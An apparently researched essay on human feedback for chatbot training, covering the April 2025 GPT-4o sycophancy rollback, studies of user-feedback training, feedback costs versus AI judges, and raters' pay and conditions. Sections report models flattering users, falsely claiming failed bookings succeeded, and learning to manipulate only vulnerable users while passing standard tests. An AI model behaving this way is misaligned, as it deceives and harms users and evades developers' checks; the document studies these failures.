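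How a developer presents the request may also matter. *From Interaction to Collaboration* (Rafner, Guloy and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard AI chatbot with one presented as "hybrid intelligence", in which people and AI work together. People shown the "hybrid intelligence" version gave significantly more detailed feedback, but they were not significantly more willing to give it or more trusting of the system. The two versions also collected feedback in different ways, so the presentation may not explain the whole difference.

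More detail won't necessarily make feedback less self-serving. A user can explain at length why they enjoyed being told that they were right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The company published two accounts of what happened.

The second and longer one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

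OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

Several rounds of testing had failed to stop the release. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

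The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs up and thumbs down, and it had just trained the model on the same signal. A model trained to collect thumbs up should do well in such a trial whether or not its advice is good. Han's team proposes a similar check for Meta's chatbot. Over ten versions, the average score from the team's heart model had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users later gave. The score predicts hearts very well, but Han and colleagues warn against using it without separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

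In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In the second, it attributes the sycophancy to several changes and calls this an early assessment. Neither account gives the weight of the thumbs signal or the results of training without it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' clicks. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, let some users try models early, and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a launch even when users seem happy.

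### Users who are open to manipulation

The GPT-4o problem was easy to notice because so many people saw it. A chatbot trained on user feedback could also learn to treat a few people badly and everyone else well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using language models to play the users and rate the answers.

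The researchers began with a small open model that had already gone through safety training. Within a few rounds of training on the simulated ratings, it encouraged drug use when users wanted encouragement, and told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations easy to manipulate and gave the rest sounder judgement. The model learned to recognise the manipulable users from what they said about themselves, and behaved harmfully only with them.

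A short calculation shows why the sensible majority doesn't protect the others. Suppose that 2% of people prefer an answer encouraging a bad habit 90% of the time, and everybody else prefers it 10% of the time. If paid raters come from the whole population and judge other people's conversations, the encouraging answer wins

$$0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1 = 11.6\%$$

of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula puts its score about 2.0 below the sensible answer's. But if users judge their own conversations, and what they write reveals which group they belong to, the encouraging answer scores 2.2 *above* the sensible one in the conversations of the 2%. Training raises the probability of high-scoring answers separately for each prompt, so the other 98% never outvote them.

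Paid raters are harder to target than users because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Raters who chat with the model themselves, as Bai's did, are an exception because they may reveal a good deal about their own tastes.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **Mixing in safety training** did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
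- **Filtering the data** with another model, which removed harmful conversations before training, often helped. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination.

The model that targeted the 2% of users at risk also scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. A developer would have to look at those users' conversations to detect the targeting.

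All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm. They acknowledge that one setting, in which people who took a harmful risk went on to enjoy it, was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if a small group gives this kind of feedback, but it doesn't measure how many real people do.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real users. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used software to screen 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might come away with false beliefs, hand over a moral judgement, or let the chatbot act for them in ways they didn't really want. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations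 that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got thumbs up at an above-average rate.

Some of these users changed their minds. In about 50 conversations, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it. "It wasn't me," one wrote. In about 50 others, people had come to believe in conspiracies or other unreal events, and most expressed no regret. Asking users again after a month would therefore reveal some of the harm that an immediate thumbs up misses, but people who still held a false belief would presumably still approve of the conversation that led to it.

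These results don't show that training on users' thumbs ratings caused the behaviour. The software sometimes misclassified conversations, and it assessed each one in isolation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also note that some people may really want to defer to a chatbot. Still, a developer that trained on these thumbs-up ratings would reward the conversations its own researchers worry about.

### Who reads the conversations

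Developers can combine users' real requests with trained raters' judgement by having the raters read the conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes how OpenAI does this with hundreds of contractors. A contractor reads a real prompt, which can include a whole conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises several answers. According to internal documents, one aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, which users' own clicks are unlikely to achieve. The drawback is that a stranger again has to guess what the user wanted, and reads the user's private conversation to do so.

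The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person lives and what they have used the chatbot for before. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which tries to remove personal information, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. In its own description of the filter, OpenAI says it can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references. A filter that caught 99% of personal details would still miss at least one in 18% of long conversations that contained 20 of them. Contractors are instructed to escalate personal information they come across, but they will already have read it.

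Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Users can hardly object to a practice they don't know about. ChatGPT has a setting that covers the use of conversations to improve OpenAI's models, but a person can leave it on without imagining that a contractor might read their messages. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't realise this, and in some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT not to share what they had written. People are even less likely to know that a developer can treat the length of their replies as a rating, because writing a long reply, unlike clicking a thumb, isn't a deliberate message to the company. Conversations also contain details about relatives, colleagues and patients, who never agreed to this use of their information.

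A developer could ask more clearly by telling users, when they first open the chatbot, that people may read some conversations, and by giving them an equally prominent way to refuse. The developer would probably lose some data, and the users who still shared their conversations would be less typical of users overall. These are drawbacks, but the current data isn't representative either.

### A reward that decided who got help

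Telling users only once that other people may read their answers may not be enough. For *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback*, Albers, Melo and colleagues (2025) recruited daily smokers and vapers through Prolific for sessions with a chatbot that prepared them to quit. The consent form said that human coaches might read their anonymised answers and background information, but during the sessions the chatbot mentioned only some of this material. The researchers acknowledge that people may not read or fully understand consent forms.

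"Human feedback" in the paper's title refers to short messages of encouragement and advice that a human coach sent to some participants between sessions, not to ratings of a chatbot. The users gave their own feedback at each new session, when the chatbot asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how much effort they had put into their last activity, such as listing their reasons for quitting. These ratings, from 679 people, became the reward for a model that decided who should get a coach's message when there weren't enough for everyone.

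The basic version of the model was designed to maximize the whole group's effort, so it sent help where it would raise effort most. In simulations, that help tended to go to people who were already doing well and wanted a message. People who were struggling often didn't want one and gained less from it. The reward formula also favored people who were doing well, because an extra point of effort counted for 0.117 if the person was above the average of 5.74 and only 0.087 if they were below it.

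When 449 participants divided 100 points among principles for allocating the messages, they gave on average only 31 to producing the largest benefit, 25 to helping those who would otherwise do worst, and 22 to treating people equally. The rest went to personal characteristics such as age and to people's own wishes. Albers and colleagues could add these principles to the reward, but some conflicted. Sending more messages to people who were struggling meant sending more to people who didn't want them.

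## What does human feedback cost, and when can AI feedback replace it?

Users' clicks cost a developer almost nothing, but a comparison from paid raters can cost several dollars. Suppose a developer wants 10,000 comparisons, each judged by three raters who take four minutes each. The raters work 2,000 hours in total, which costs $40,000 at $20 an hour or $200,000 at $100. Training, checks, unusable work and a vendor's share can more than double that cost.

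### A full budget

| Item | Assumption | Hours | At $20 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable judgements | 30,000 at four minutes each | 2,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Replacing bad work | The developer discards one judgement in five | 500 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Checks | One repeated item or golden question per ten judgements | 250 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Training | 50 raters, five hours each | 250 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
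| Vendor's share | A third of the final bill | – | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | | 3,000 | $90,000 | $450,000 |

The vendor's share is the best documented of these assumptions. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Mercor's gross margin, the part of revenue left after direct costs, rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects the margin to reach 46% next year and 56% in 2030, partly because its mix of services will change. The figures for discarded work and training are guesses, and the total leaves out the developer's own staff.

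The totals come to $3 or $15 per judgement. That fits an estimate in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the statistical overview with the same title) that one human preference in 2026 costs around $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. The cost depends on the time each judgement takes as much as on the rate of pay. If the specialists needed ten minutes per judgement, the limit Wen's students had for each program, the $450,000 total would rise to about $1.07 million.

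The textbook treats a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. The vendor typically delivers the data in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer discards more of the data from those weeks than from later ones. By week four or five, the data should visibly improve the model. A team that isn't ready by then still has to keep collecting data, and it may be paying people to rate answers from a model it doesn't trust. Millions of dollars' worth of data probably never reach a final model.

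Comparisons also become outdated as models change, so developers keep buying ratings of their current models' answers. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Fourteen rounds at the lower budget would cost $1.26 million.

### More raters, more prompts or better raters

Most of the budget would shrink by two-thirds if one person judged each comparison instead of three. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each rater independently finds it 70% of the time. The majority of three raters is then right with probability

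$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

Five raters raise this to 84%. The gain is much smaller if the raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that raters are right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the comparisons, but only 10% of the time on the rest, where a confident tone misleads nearly everyone. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall.

| Raters per comparison | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared bias |
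|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% |
| 25 | 98% | 75% |

Even when raters' errors are independent, a developer usually learns more by collecting one label on each of many prompts than several labels on each of fewer prompts. As a rough rule, $n$ labels that are each right with probability $p$ are worth $n(2p-1)^2$ perfect ones. If $p = 0.7$, 30,000 comparisons with one rater each are worth 4,800 perfect labels, while 10,000 majority votes of three are worth only about 3,200. Training on all three votes separately would recover the difference, but the reward model would still be trained on only a third as many prompts.

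*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found a similar result in experiments on labelling emotions in conversations. Spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer at all 15 budget levels, with a statistically significant difference at 14. The second additional label on an item reduced prediction error by only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Chatbot ratings may behave differently, but the arithmetic gives no reason to expect the opposite result.

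Testing a model can require more raters per item than training one. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that, in simulations with 1,000 total ratings, two measures gave statistically significant results with 40 or 100 ratings per item, depending on how the researchers simulated the raters. A sensible compromise is to have one rater for most comparisons and ten or more for a small random sample, which also shows where groups disagree.

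The same rule can be used to price better raters. Labels from someone who is right 90% of the time are worth four times as much as labels from someone who is right 70% of the time (0.64 against 0.16), so a $100 specialist is slightly too expensive if the alternative is a $20 generalist whose errors are random. But if the generalists share a bias, adding more of them cannot raise accuracy above 75% in the example above. Specialists are therefore worth the money for medical answers, where laypeople could barely tell the chatbots apart.

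### Advertised rates in late 2026

Twenty dollars an hour is now a low rate for this work, at least in job advertisements. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026), which collects listings from many platforms, showed a median of $50 an hour on December 5, based on 3,262 advertised rates. At $50 an hour, the full budget comes to $225,000.

| Kind of work | Advertised hourly rate, early December 2026 |
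|---|---|
| All AI training work | Median $50, typically $35–$150 |
| Coding | Median $60, typically $35–$140 |
| Mathematics and science (open to US residents) | Median $90 |
| Medicine and nursing | Platform medians from $37 to $180 |
| Law | Platform medians from $20 to $141 |
| Finance and accounting | Platform medians from $18 to $180 |

The coding figures come from *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) and the figures for other specialist fields come from *The AI Training Rate Card*, both published by AITraining.jobs. The job closest to ordinary chatbot rating is "Prompt & Response Evaluator" at the vendor micro1, which pays $40 to $70. AITraining.jobs lists it among the similar roles on *Technical Interviewer, AI Expert at Weekday, $50–$60/hr*.

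For roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform in a typical kind of work advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Individual advertisements can offer more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, reports pay of up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. At $400 an hour, the full budget would be $1.8 million.

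These advertised rates may overstate what raters earn per hour, because raters may also spend unpaid time applying, taking tests and waiting for tasks. The rates also don't show how many people a platform hired at each level of pay. AITraining.jobs earns commission on some sign-ups, so it has a reason to make the work look attractive. For a developer, advertised rates are still a useful guide to the price of recruiting, not including the vendor's share.

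### What the industry spends

Large developers don't publish what they spend on ratings, so the best evidence comes from vendors. 茄子 reports that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of which (roughly $560 million) came from companies that develop foundation models. Mercor's June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and the company expected that rate to reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year.

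Investors expect further growth. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable.

Only part of this money pays for comparisons. Mercor's contractors also do professional tasks and grade work against rubrics, and the company sells evaluations. Its revenue is good evidence that developers still pay for human expertise, but weak evidence that they still need many people to compare answers.

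### How AI feedback works

An AI judge receives the user's prompt, two answers and instructions on what makes an answer good, then picks one. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, the best-known form of AI feedback. The textbook describes it in two steps. First, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles, and the developer trains it on the revisions. Then a model compares pairs of answers using a principle from the same list, and the developer uses its choices for reinforcement learning. People still write the principles but no longer judge each pair. The original experiment combined AI comparisons with human ones, so it didn't show whether AI feedback could work without human comparisons.

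Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI feedback directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using Google's PaLM 2 models. They trained one set of models on human comparisons and another on a large model's choices, then had people evaluate the results. The baseline was a model trained on neither.

| | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
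| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers that people judged harmless (baseline: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human choices, summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human choices, helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human choices, harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The reward models trained on AI feedback were worse at predicting people's choices, yet people liked the resulting chatbots at least as much. Agreement with people seems to be an imperfect guide to how useful a judge is. In another test, Lee and colleagues had the AI judge label summaries under two sets of instructions. The instructions that produced the less accurate reward model led to summaries that people preferred 59% of the time. Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no further improvement.

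This was strong evidence for AI feedback, even with 2023 models. But the evaluators only ranked the answers or judged whether they were harmless, so an error that appealed to both the AI judge and the evaluators would have gone unnoticed. Both kinds of training also made summaries longer. Correcting for length lowered the models' win rates against the baseline to 61% for human feedback and 59% for AI feedback.

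### The price of an AI judgement

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents in 2023, compared with 67 cents for a human one. By 2026, the textbook puts an AI preference at less than a cent, which widens the gap to at least a hundredfold. Judging all 10,000 comparisons in both orders with AI would cost at most $200, compared with the $90,000 budgeted for human raters. A judge that searches for sources or runs code costs more, but even at 50 cents a comparison the total would be $5,000.

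However, a developer with access to a model good enough to judge answers can also have that model write answers and train on those, so the price of a label isn't always the right comparison. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that judging can require more computation than writing, because the judge has to read the prompt and both answers. The paper concludes that replacing people with AI in the usual method may be a poor choice on both quality and cost, though it describes the approach as promising when the answers are varied and the judge is good. This argument matters most to developers who are copying a stronger model, since a developer whose own model is the strongest has nothing better to copy.

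### What AI judges get wrong

The textbook's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences have little noise but a lot of bias. The part about AI is well supported. Lee's team averaged the results from both orders of the answers, which counters order bias but not an AI judge's preference for long answers or for its own style. Collecting more labels from the same judge doesn't remove those biases either.

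The part about people is too generous, because raters flagged fewer errors in assertive answers even though those answers contained more. An AI judge may be less biased than a hurried rater on some questions, particularly if it can check facts. Developers have to compare the two on their own kind of task rather than assume that people are right.

New tasks are a bigger problem. The statistical overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists overconfidence and distribution shift (a change in the kind of material a model handles) among the weaknesses of AI judges. A judge that works well on everyday questions may misjudge a report written to one company's private standards. It will still pick an answer, often as consistently as before, so the developer gets no warning. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), mostly Microsoft researchers, argue that the items that are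 hard for an AI judge are often the ones that matter most when a developer adapts a model to a specialised task.

### Sending only some items to people

A mixed scheme uses AI for the easy comparisons and people for the rest, but it needs a way to tell them apart without asking people about all of them. Xu and colleagues have a general-purpose model label every comparison and then train a reward model on those labels. If the reward model gives the chosen answer a much higher score than the rejected one, the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. If the scores are close, people judge the pair. If the rejected answer scores much higher, the software reverses the label. The researchers then train a new reward model on the corrected data and repeat the process.

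On Anthropic's public dataset and the Reddit summaries, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Chatbots trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on all the human labels. But success was measured by agreement with the existing human labels, and Wu's raters agreed with those in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time, so reproducing the labels accurately doesn't necessarily show what people want.

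The scheme can also miss consistent errors. If an AI judge always favours confident answers, its labels fit a clear pattern, so the reward model will count the mistakes as easy cases and no person will see them. The reward model may even reverse correct labels that break the pattern. Xu's team does check some of the easy cases, but fewer than one in 1,000 of all comparisons, or fewer than ten in a set of 10,000. If the judge were wrong on a tenth of the easy cases, even ten checks would find no error 35% of the time.

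A random sample fixes this cheaply. The developer could send people the hardest 700 of the 10,000 comparisons and a random 300 of the others. Generalists could judge these 1,000 comparisons for $9,000, at $9 each. Specialists could judge them for $45,000, half the price of having generalists judge all 10,000. From the 300 random comparisons, the developer could estimate a 10% error rate to within about 3.5 percentage points and see whether the errors had something in common.

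Other studies suggest that developers should budget for more human review than the model's error rate implies. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model labels data, criticises its own labels, and passes the doubtful ones to people. If the model is right 85% of the time, a perfect critic would send people only 15% of the labels. Real critics miss some errors, so the researchers recommend a larger human budget. A 10% buffer nearly closed the gap in the final model's performance on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

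People and AI can also work on the same item. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) measured how often different labelling methods agreed with a dataset that people had verified, and reported two figures for each method. AI alone agreed 75% and 63% of the time, people without AI tools 81% and 76%, and AI guided by human judgements and similar examples 93% and 84%. The comparison would favour the combined method if the people who verified the dataset had also used AI tools, but the gap is large.

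A third approach uses a few human labels to predict labels for many more items. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) makes these predictions from a model's internal activity. It used 500 human labels, one hundredth of the full set of 50,000. Four people judged 250 pairs of answers from models trained this way and models trained on other labels, including the full human set. They preferred the models trained on predicted labels under one training method, but those trained on the full set under DPO. Savings of this size are possible, but they depend on how well the training method tolerates wrong labels.

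### Are human ratings becoming marginal?

The case for replacing human raters with AI begins with price. AI judgements are already at least a hundred times cheaper, and they keep getting cheaper and better, while an hour of a person's time costs much the same. If AI judges in 2023 could match human feedback on summaries and everyday help, current ones should match it on far more tasks. Human raters also contradict themselves within days, miss errors in code they can't follow, and sometimes paste the work into a chatbot. Programs can score mathematics and software, and AI judges with rubrics can cover much of the rest.

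Vendors seem to be preparing for this. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor bought Deeptune in July 2026. Deeptune designs simulated software environments in which models can learn by completing tasks, and some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback in places. Dina also reports that Mercor expects foundation model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Much of the remaining human work may consist of designing tasks and writing criteria.

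However, the only way to tell whether an AI judge reflects what people want is to ask them. AI judges learned their standards partly from earlier human ratings, which can't show how people will react to a new product or a new style of answer. Checking with people matters more when AI labels are cheap, because one hidden bias can then affect millions of comparisons. On questions of taste and contested values, people's opinions are what the developer is trying to find out, and a more capable judge can only guess them better.

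Developers' behaviour partly supports this view. According to the textbook, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI preferences perform comparably. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also plans to seek customers among Chinese model developers. But companies may keep buying human data out of caution or habit, and it's unclear how much of Mercor's growth comes from comparisons rather than other expert work.

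The two cases are compatible if people make fewer comparisons but each one matters more. The evidence already favours AI judges for routine requests, with humans checking a random sample. It doesn't yet favour them for new tasks or contested values, mainly because nobody has published a good test with current models.

Such a test would train copies of one current model on the same prompts, using human comparisons for one, AI comparisons for another and a mixture for a third. Experts with enough time and access to sources would then check the answers, and users would say some weeks later whether the advice had helped. The test should include tasks unlike any the AI judge had seen. If the AI-trained copy did as well as the others on those too, human comparisons would add little to training. Developers could also publish how many human comparisons they used for each recent model and how much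 worse the model was without them, so outsiders could see whether the need for them is shrinking.

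## How are raters paid and treated?

Raters can earn much less per hour than a job advertisement offers, because platforms often pay only for the tasks they accept. Suppose a contractor spends 30 hours in one week on a job that pays $40 an hour:

| Activity | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Taking qualification tests | 2 | $0 |
| Training and reading instructions | 2 | $0 |
| Waiting for tasks | 6 | $0 |
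| Tasks the platform rejects | 2 | $0 |
| Tasks the platform accepts | 18 | $720 |
| Total | 30 | $720 |

The contractor actually earns $24 an hour, 60% of the advertised rate. US contractors also owe the employer's half of payroll tax, about 7% of earnings, which leaves roughly $22 an hour before the taxes that every employee pays.

Unpaid preparation lowers raters' effective hourly pay most when a project is short. If someone spends five unpaid hours on an interview, tests and training and then gets 200 hours of paid work, the preparation is about 2% of their total time. If the project stops after 10 paid hours, it is a third.

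### A union's survey of American data workers

The hours in that example are invented, but the kinds of unpaid time are real. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the advocacy organisation TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 data workers in the US between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They shared the survey on social media and through networks of workers. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Some rated search results or wrote content, so the figures don't describe chatbot raters alone.

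The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. With eight hours of unpaid waiting each week, that person's pay would average less than $12 an hour.

| | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Got no pay for qualification tests | 53% |
| Got no pay for training | 26% |
| Spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks | 66% |
| Spent more than eight hours a week waiting | 26% |
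| Got paid when no tasks were available | 30% |
| Had experienced a suspension | 31% |
| Had health insurance from their employer | 23% |
| Relied on public assistance | 25% |

Contractors reported median pay of $20.50 an hour, about the same as full-time employees ($21) and well above part-time employees ($14.60). But 56% of contractors got no pay for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Contractors also have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime.

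Time limits can also reduce pay. A Telus worker described having five minutes to review a video and being paid for only those five even if the job took ten. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers, said some tasks expired after an hour and paid nothing if the rater hadn't finished.

Workers also risk suspension, and 88% of those who had been suspended got no pay during that time. One Outlier worker lost access for three months for supposedly breaking the platform's guidelines. Support replied with what looked like an automated template, and the worker regained access only because a manager intervened. Another worker said a colleague had waited two years for close to $1,000 held in a suspended account.

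The union wasn't a neutral investigator. In their questionnaire, the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, TechEquity and AWU-CWA wrote that they wanted the results to inform policy and help worker organisations "build worker power". People with a grievance had more reason to respond, and people in workers' networks were more likely to see the survey. Some of the published percentages also conflict. For example, contractors make up 19% of respondents in one place and 23% in another.

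The survey is therefore good evidence that unpaid tests, waiting and suspensions happen at several large vendors, but not of how common they are among all raters. I trust the wage figures more than those on worry or frustration, since an unhappy worker has no obvious reason to misremember an hourly rate. Vendors could improve on the survey by publishing pay alongside all the hours people spend on their platforms, though they may not record time spent waiting.

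### What workers like about it

Many respondents wanted to keep these jobs. They valued working from home and choosing their own hours, especially if they were ill, disabled or looking after someone. One rater on Google projects had caught COVID three times while working on a campus, with worse lasting symptoms each time, and moved to online work to avoid another infection. About a third of respondents reported a disability. For some of them the realistic alternative is no job, so the work can be worth having even at a low wage. Having no alternative may also make them less able to refuse bad terms.

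Some people enjoyed the work itself and made friends through it. One Telus worker said the job "could be perfect" if the employer fixed some of the problems.

Several of those problems affect the ratings as well as the raters. More than half of respondents with a target time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 14% of all respondents thought the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. In late 2024, Google stopped encouraging raters to skip material that needed expertise they lacked, and told them to rate the parts they understood.

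Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said managers told raters to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, when they didn't know something, because independent research took too long.

### Lower-income countries

The best-known case of low pay comes from Kenya. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, TIME magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI's contractor Sama had paid workers there as little as $1.32 an hour after tax. The workers read tens of thousands of passages of toxic text, including descriptions of murder and child sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train ChatGPT to detect and filter out such language. They labelled harmful text rather than choosing between a chatbot's answers, but the finished chatbot's safety depended on their work.

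Later accounts give similar figures for data work in general. ICCR, a coalition of investors that presses companies on social issues, says that platform workers in less developed economies earn as little as $2 an hour once unpaid time is counted, though this is the bottom of the range and not a typical wage. According to an essay for the Social Science Research Council, workers in Asia, Latin America and Africa earn less than $2 an hour. Neither figure separates chatbot raters from people who transcribe audio or label photographs.

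Pay differs enough between countries to support a trade in accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. One advertisement promised over $1,000 a week and showed a dashboard associated with Outlier. If the platform closes a bought account, the person working through it presumably has little chance of recovering their pay. The developer also gets a false record of where its raters live, which undermines any attempt to recruit a representative group.

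Poor treatment also occurs in richer countries. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* (August 2025) reports accusations of underpayment and wage theft against the companies that manage data work. It also follows a man in Brighton, England, who answered an Outlier advertisement before starting a PhD.

### Disturbing material and ordinary answers

Most of the evidence of psychological harm comes from work with violent, sexual or hateful material. In the union's survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. A Telus worker described watching videos of people dying and cats being tortured, and feared having no work after refusing such tasks. A rater with post-traumatic stress disorder was afraid of being fired for complaining.

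Sixty-two percent of respondents said their employer provided no mental health support, 22% had access to therapy by phone or video, and only 1% had a limit on their time with such material.

Six contractors made stronger claims in *Schuster v. Scale AI*, a proposed class action filed in federal court in California in January 2025. According to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, they allege severe psychological harm from "deeply unsettling, often traumatic" content on Outlier. The National Law Review lists depression, anxiety and PTSD among the alleged injuries, along with "moral injury", the lasting distress that can come from acting against one's own values. Moral injury is a plausible risk for people whose job is to provoke a chatbot, since they may have to write abuse themselves.

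These are allegations, and the survey relies on self-reported health. Neither compares raters with similar people in other jobs, so they can't show how often this work makes someone ill. The accounts agree on what makes the harm worse, such as long stretches without a break, no one to talk to afterwards, and no safe way to refuse.

There is little evidence that comparing two recipes or two cover letters harms raters. But an ordinary queue can also contain a user's suicidal message, and raters may be shown a kind of task they didn't sign up for. When people who do everyday rating describe distress, they mostly blame the terms of the job, which better filtering of prompts would not change. Krista Pawloski, who works on MTurk, said that workers would leave their computers on overnight and start at 3 am if a well-paid task appeared.

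### Specialists and cancelled projects

Professional credentials bring higher pay but not much more security. For *You Could Be Next*, published by The Verge and New York Magazine in March 2026, Dzieza spoke to more than 30 people who produce or grade training data. Most of them asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

Katya, a former journalist and content marketer, answered an advertisement for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. After an interview with an AI, Mercor hired her to write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. She enjoyed the work and was saving for the first and last month's rent on an apartment, but Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She received another offer at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after signing. A later project was similar to the first, but it paid $8 an hour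 less and gave her the same time for harder tasks.

Lindsay, an illustrator in her 50s, was tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, along with about 5,000 others. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project, which workers had expected to last until the end of the year, and invited them to join another at $16 an hour. Workers found that it was the same job. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively recruit in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at $16 if they wanted to.

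Mercor disputes some of this. When Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reported the end of the Meta project, a spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but wouldn't say which details were wrong. Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. According to Business Insider, Mercor's chief executive has said that its pay averages $95 an hour, compared with about $30 at Scale and Surge. The average could be that high even with a few thousand people on $16 an hour, if others earn several times as much.

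Some specialists are well paid. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. In *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler recalls starting after someone in a writers' Facebook group mentioned that Mercor was paying $150 an hour. But according to Longreads, she was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

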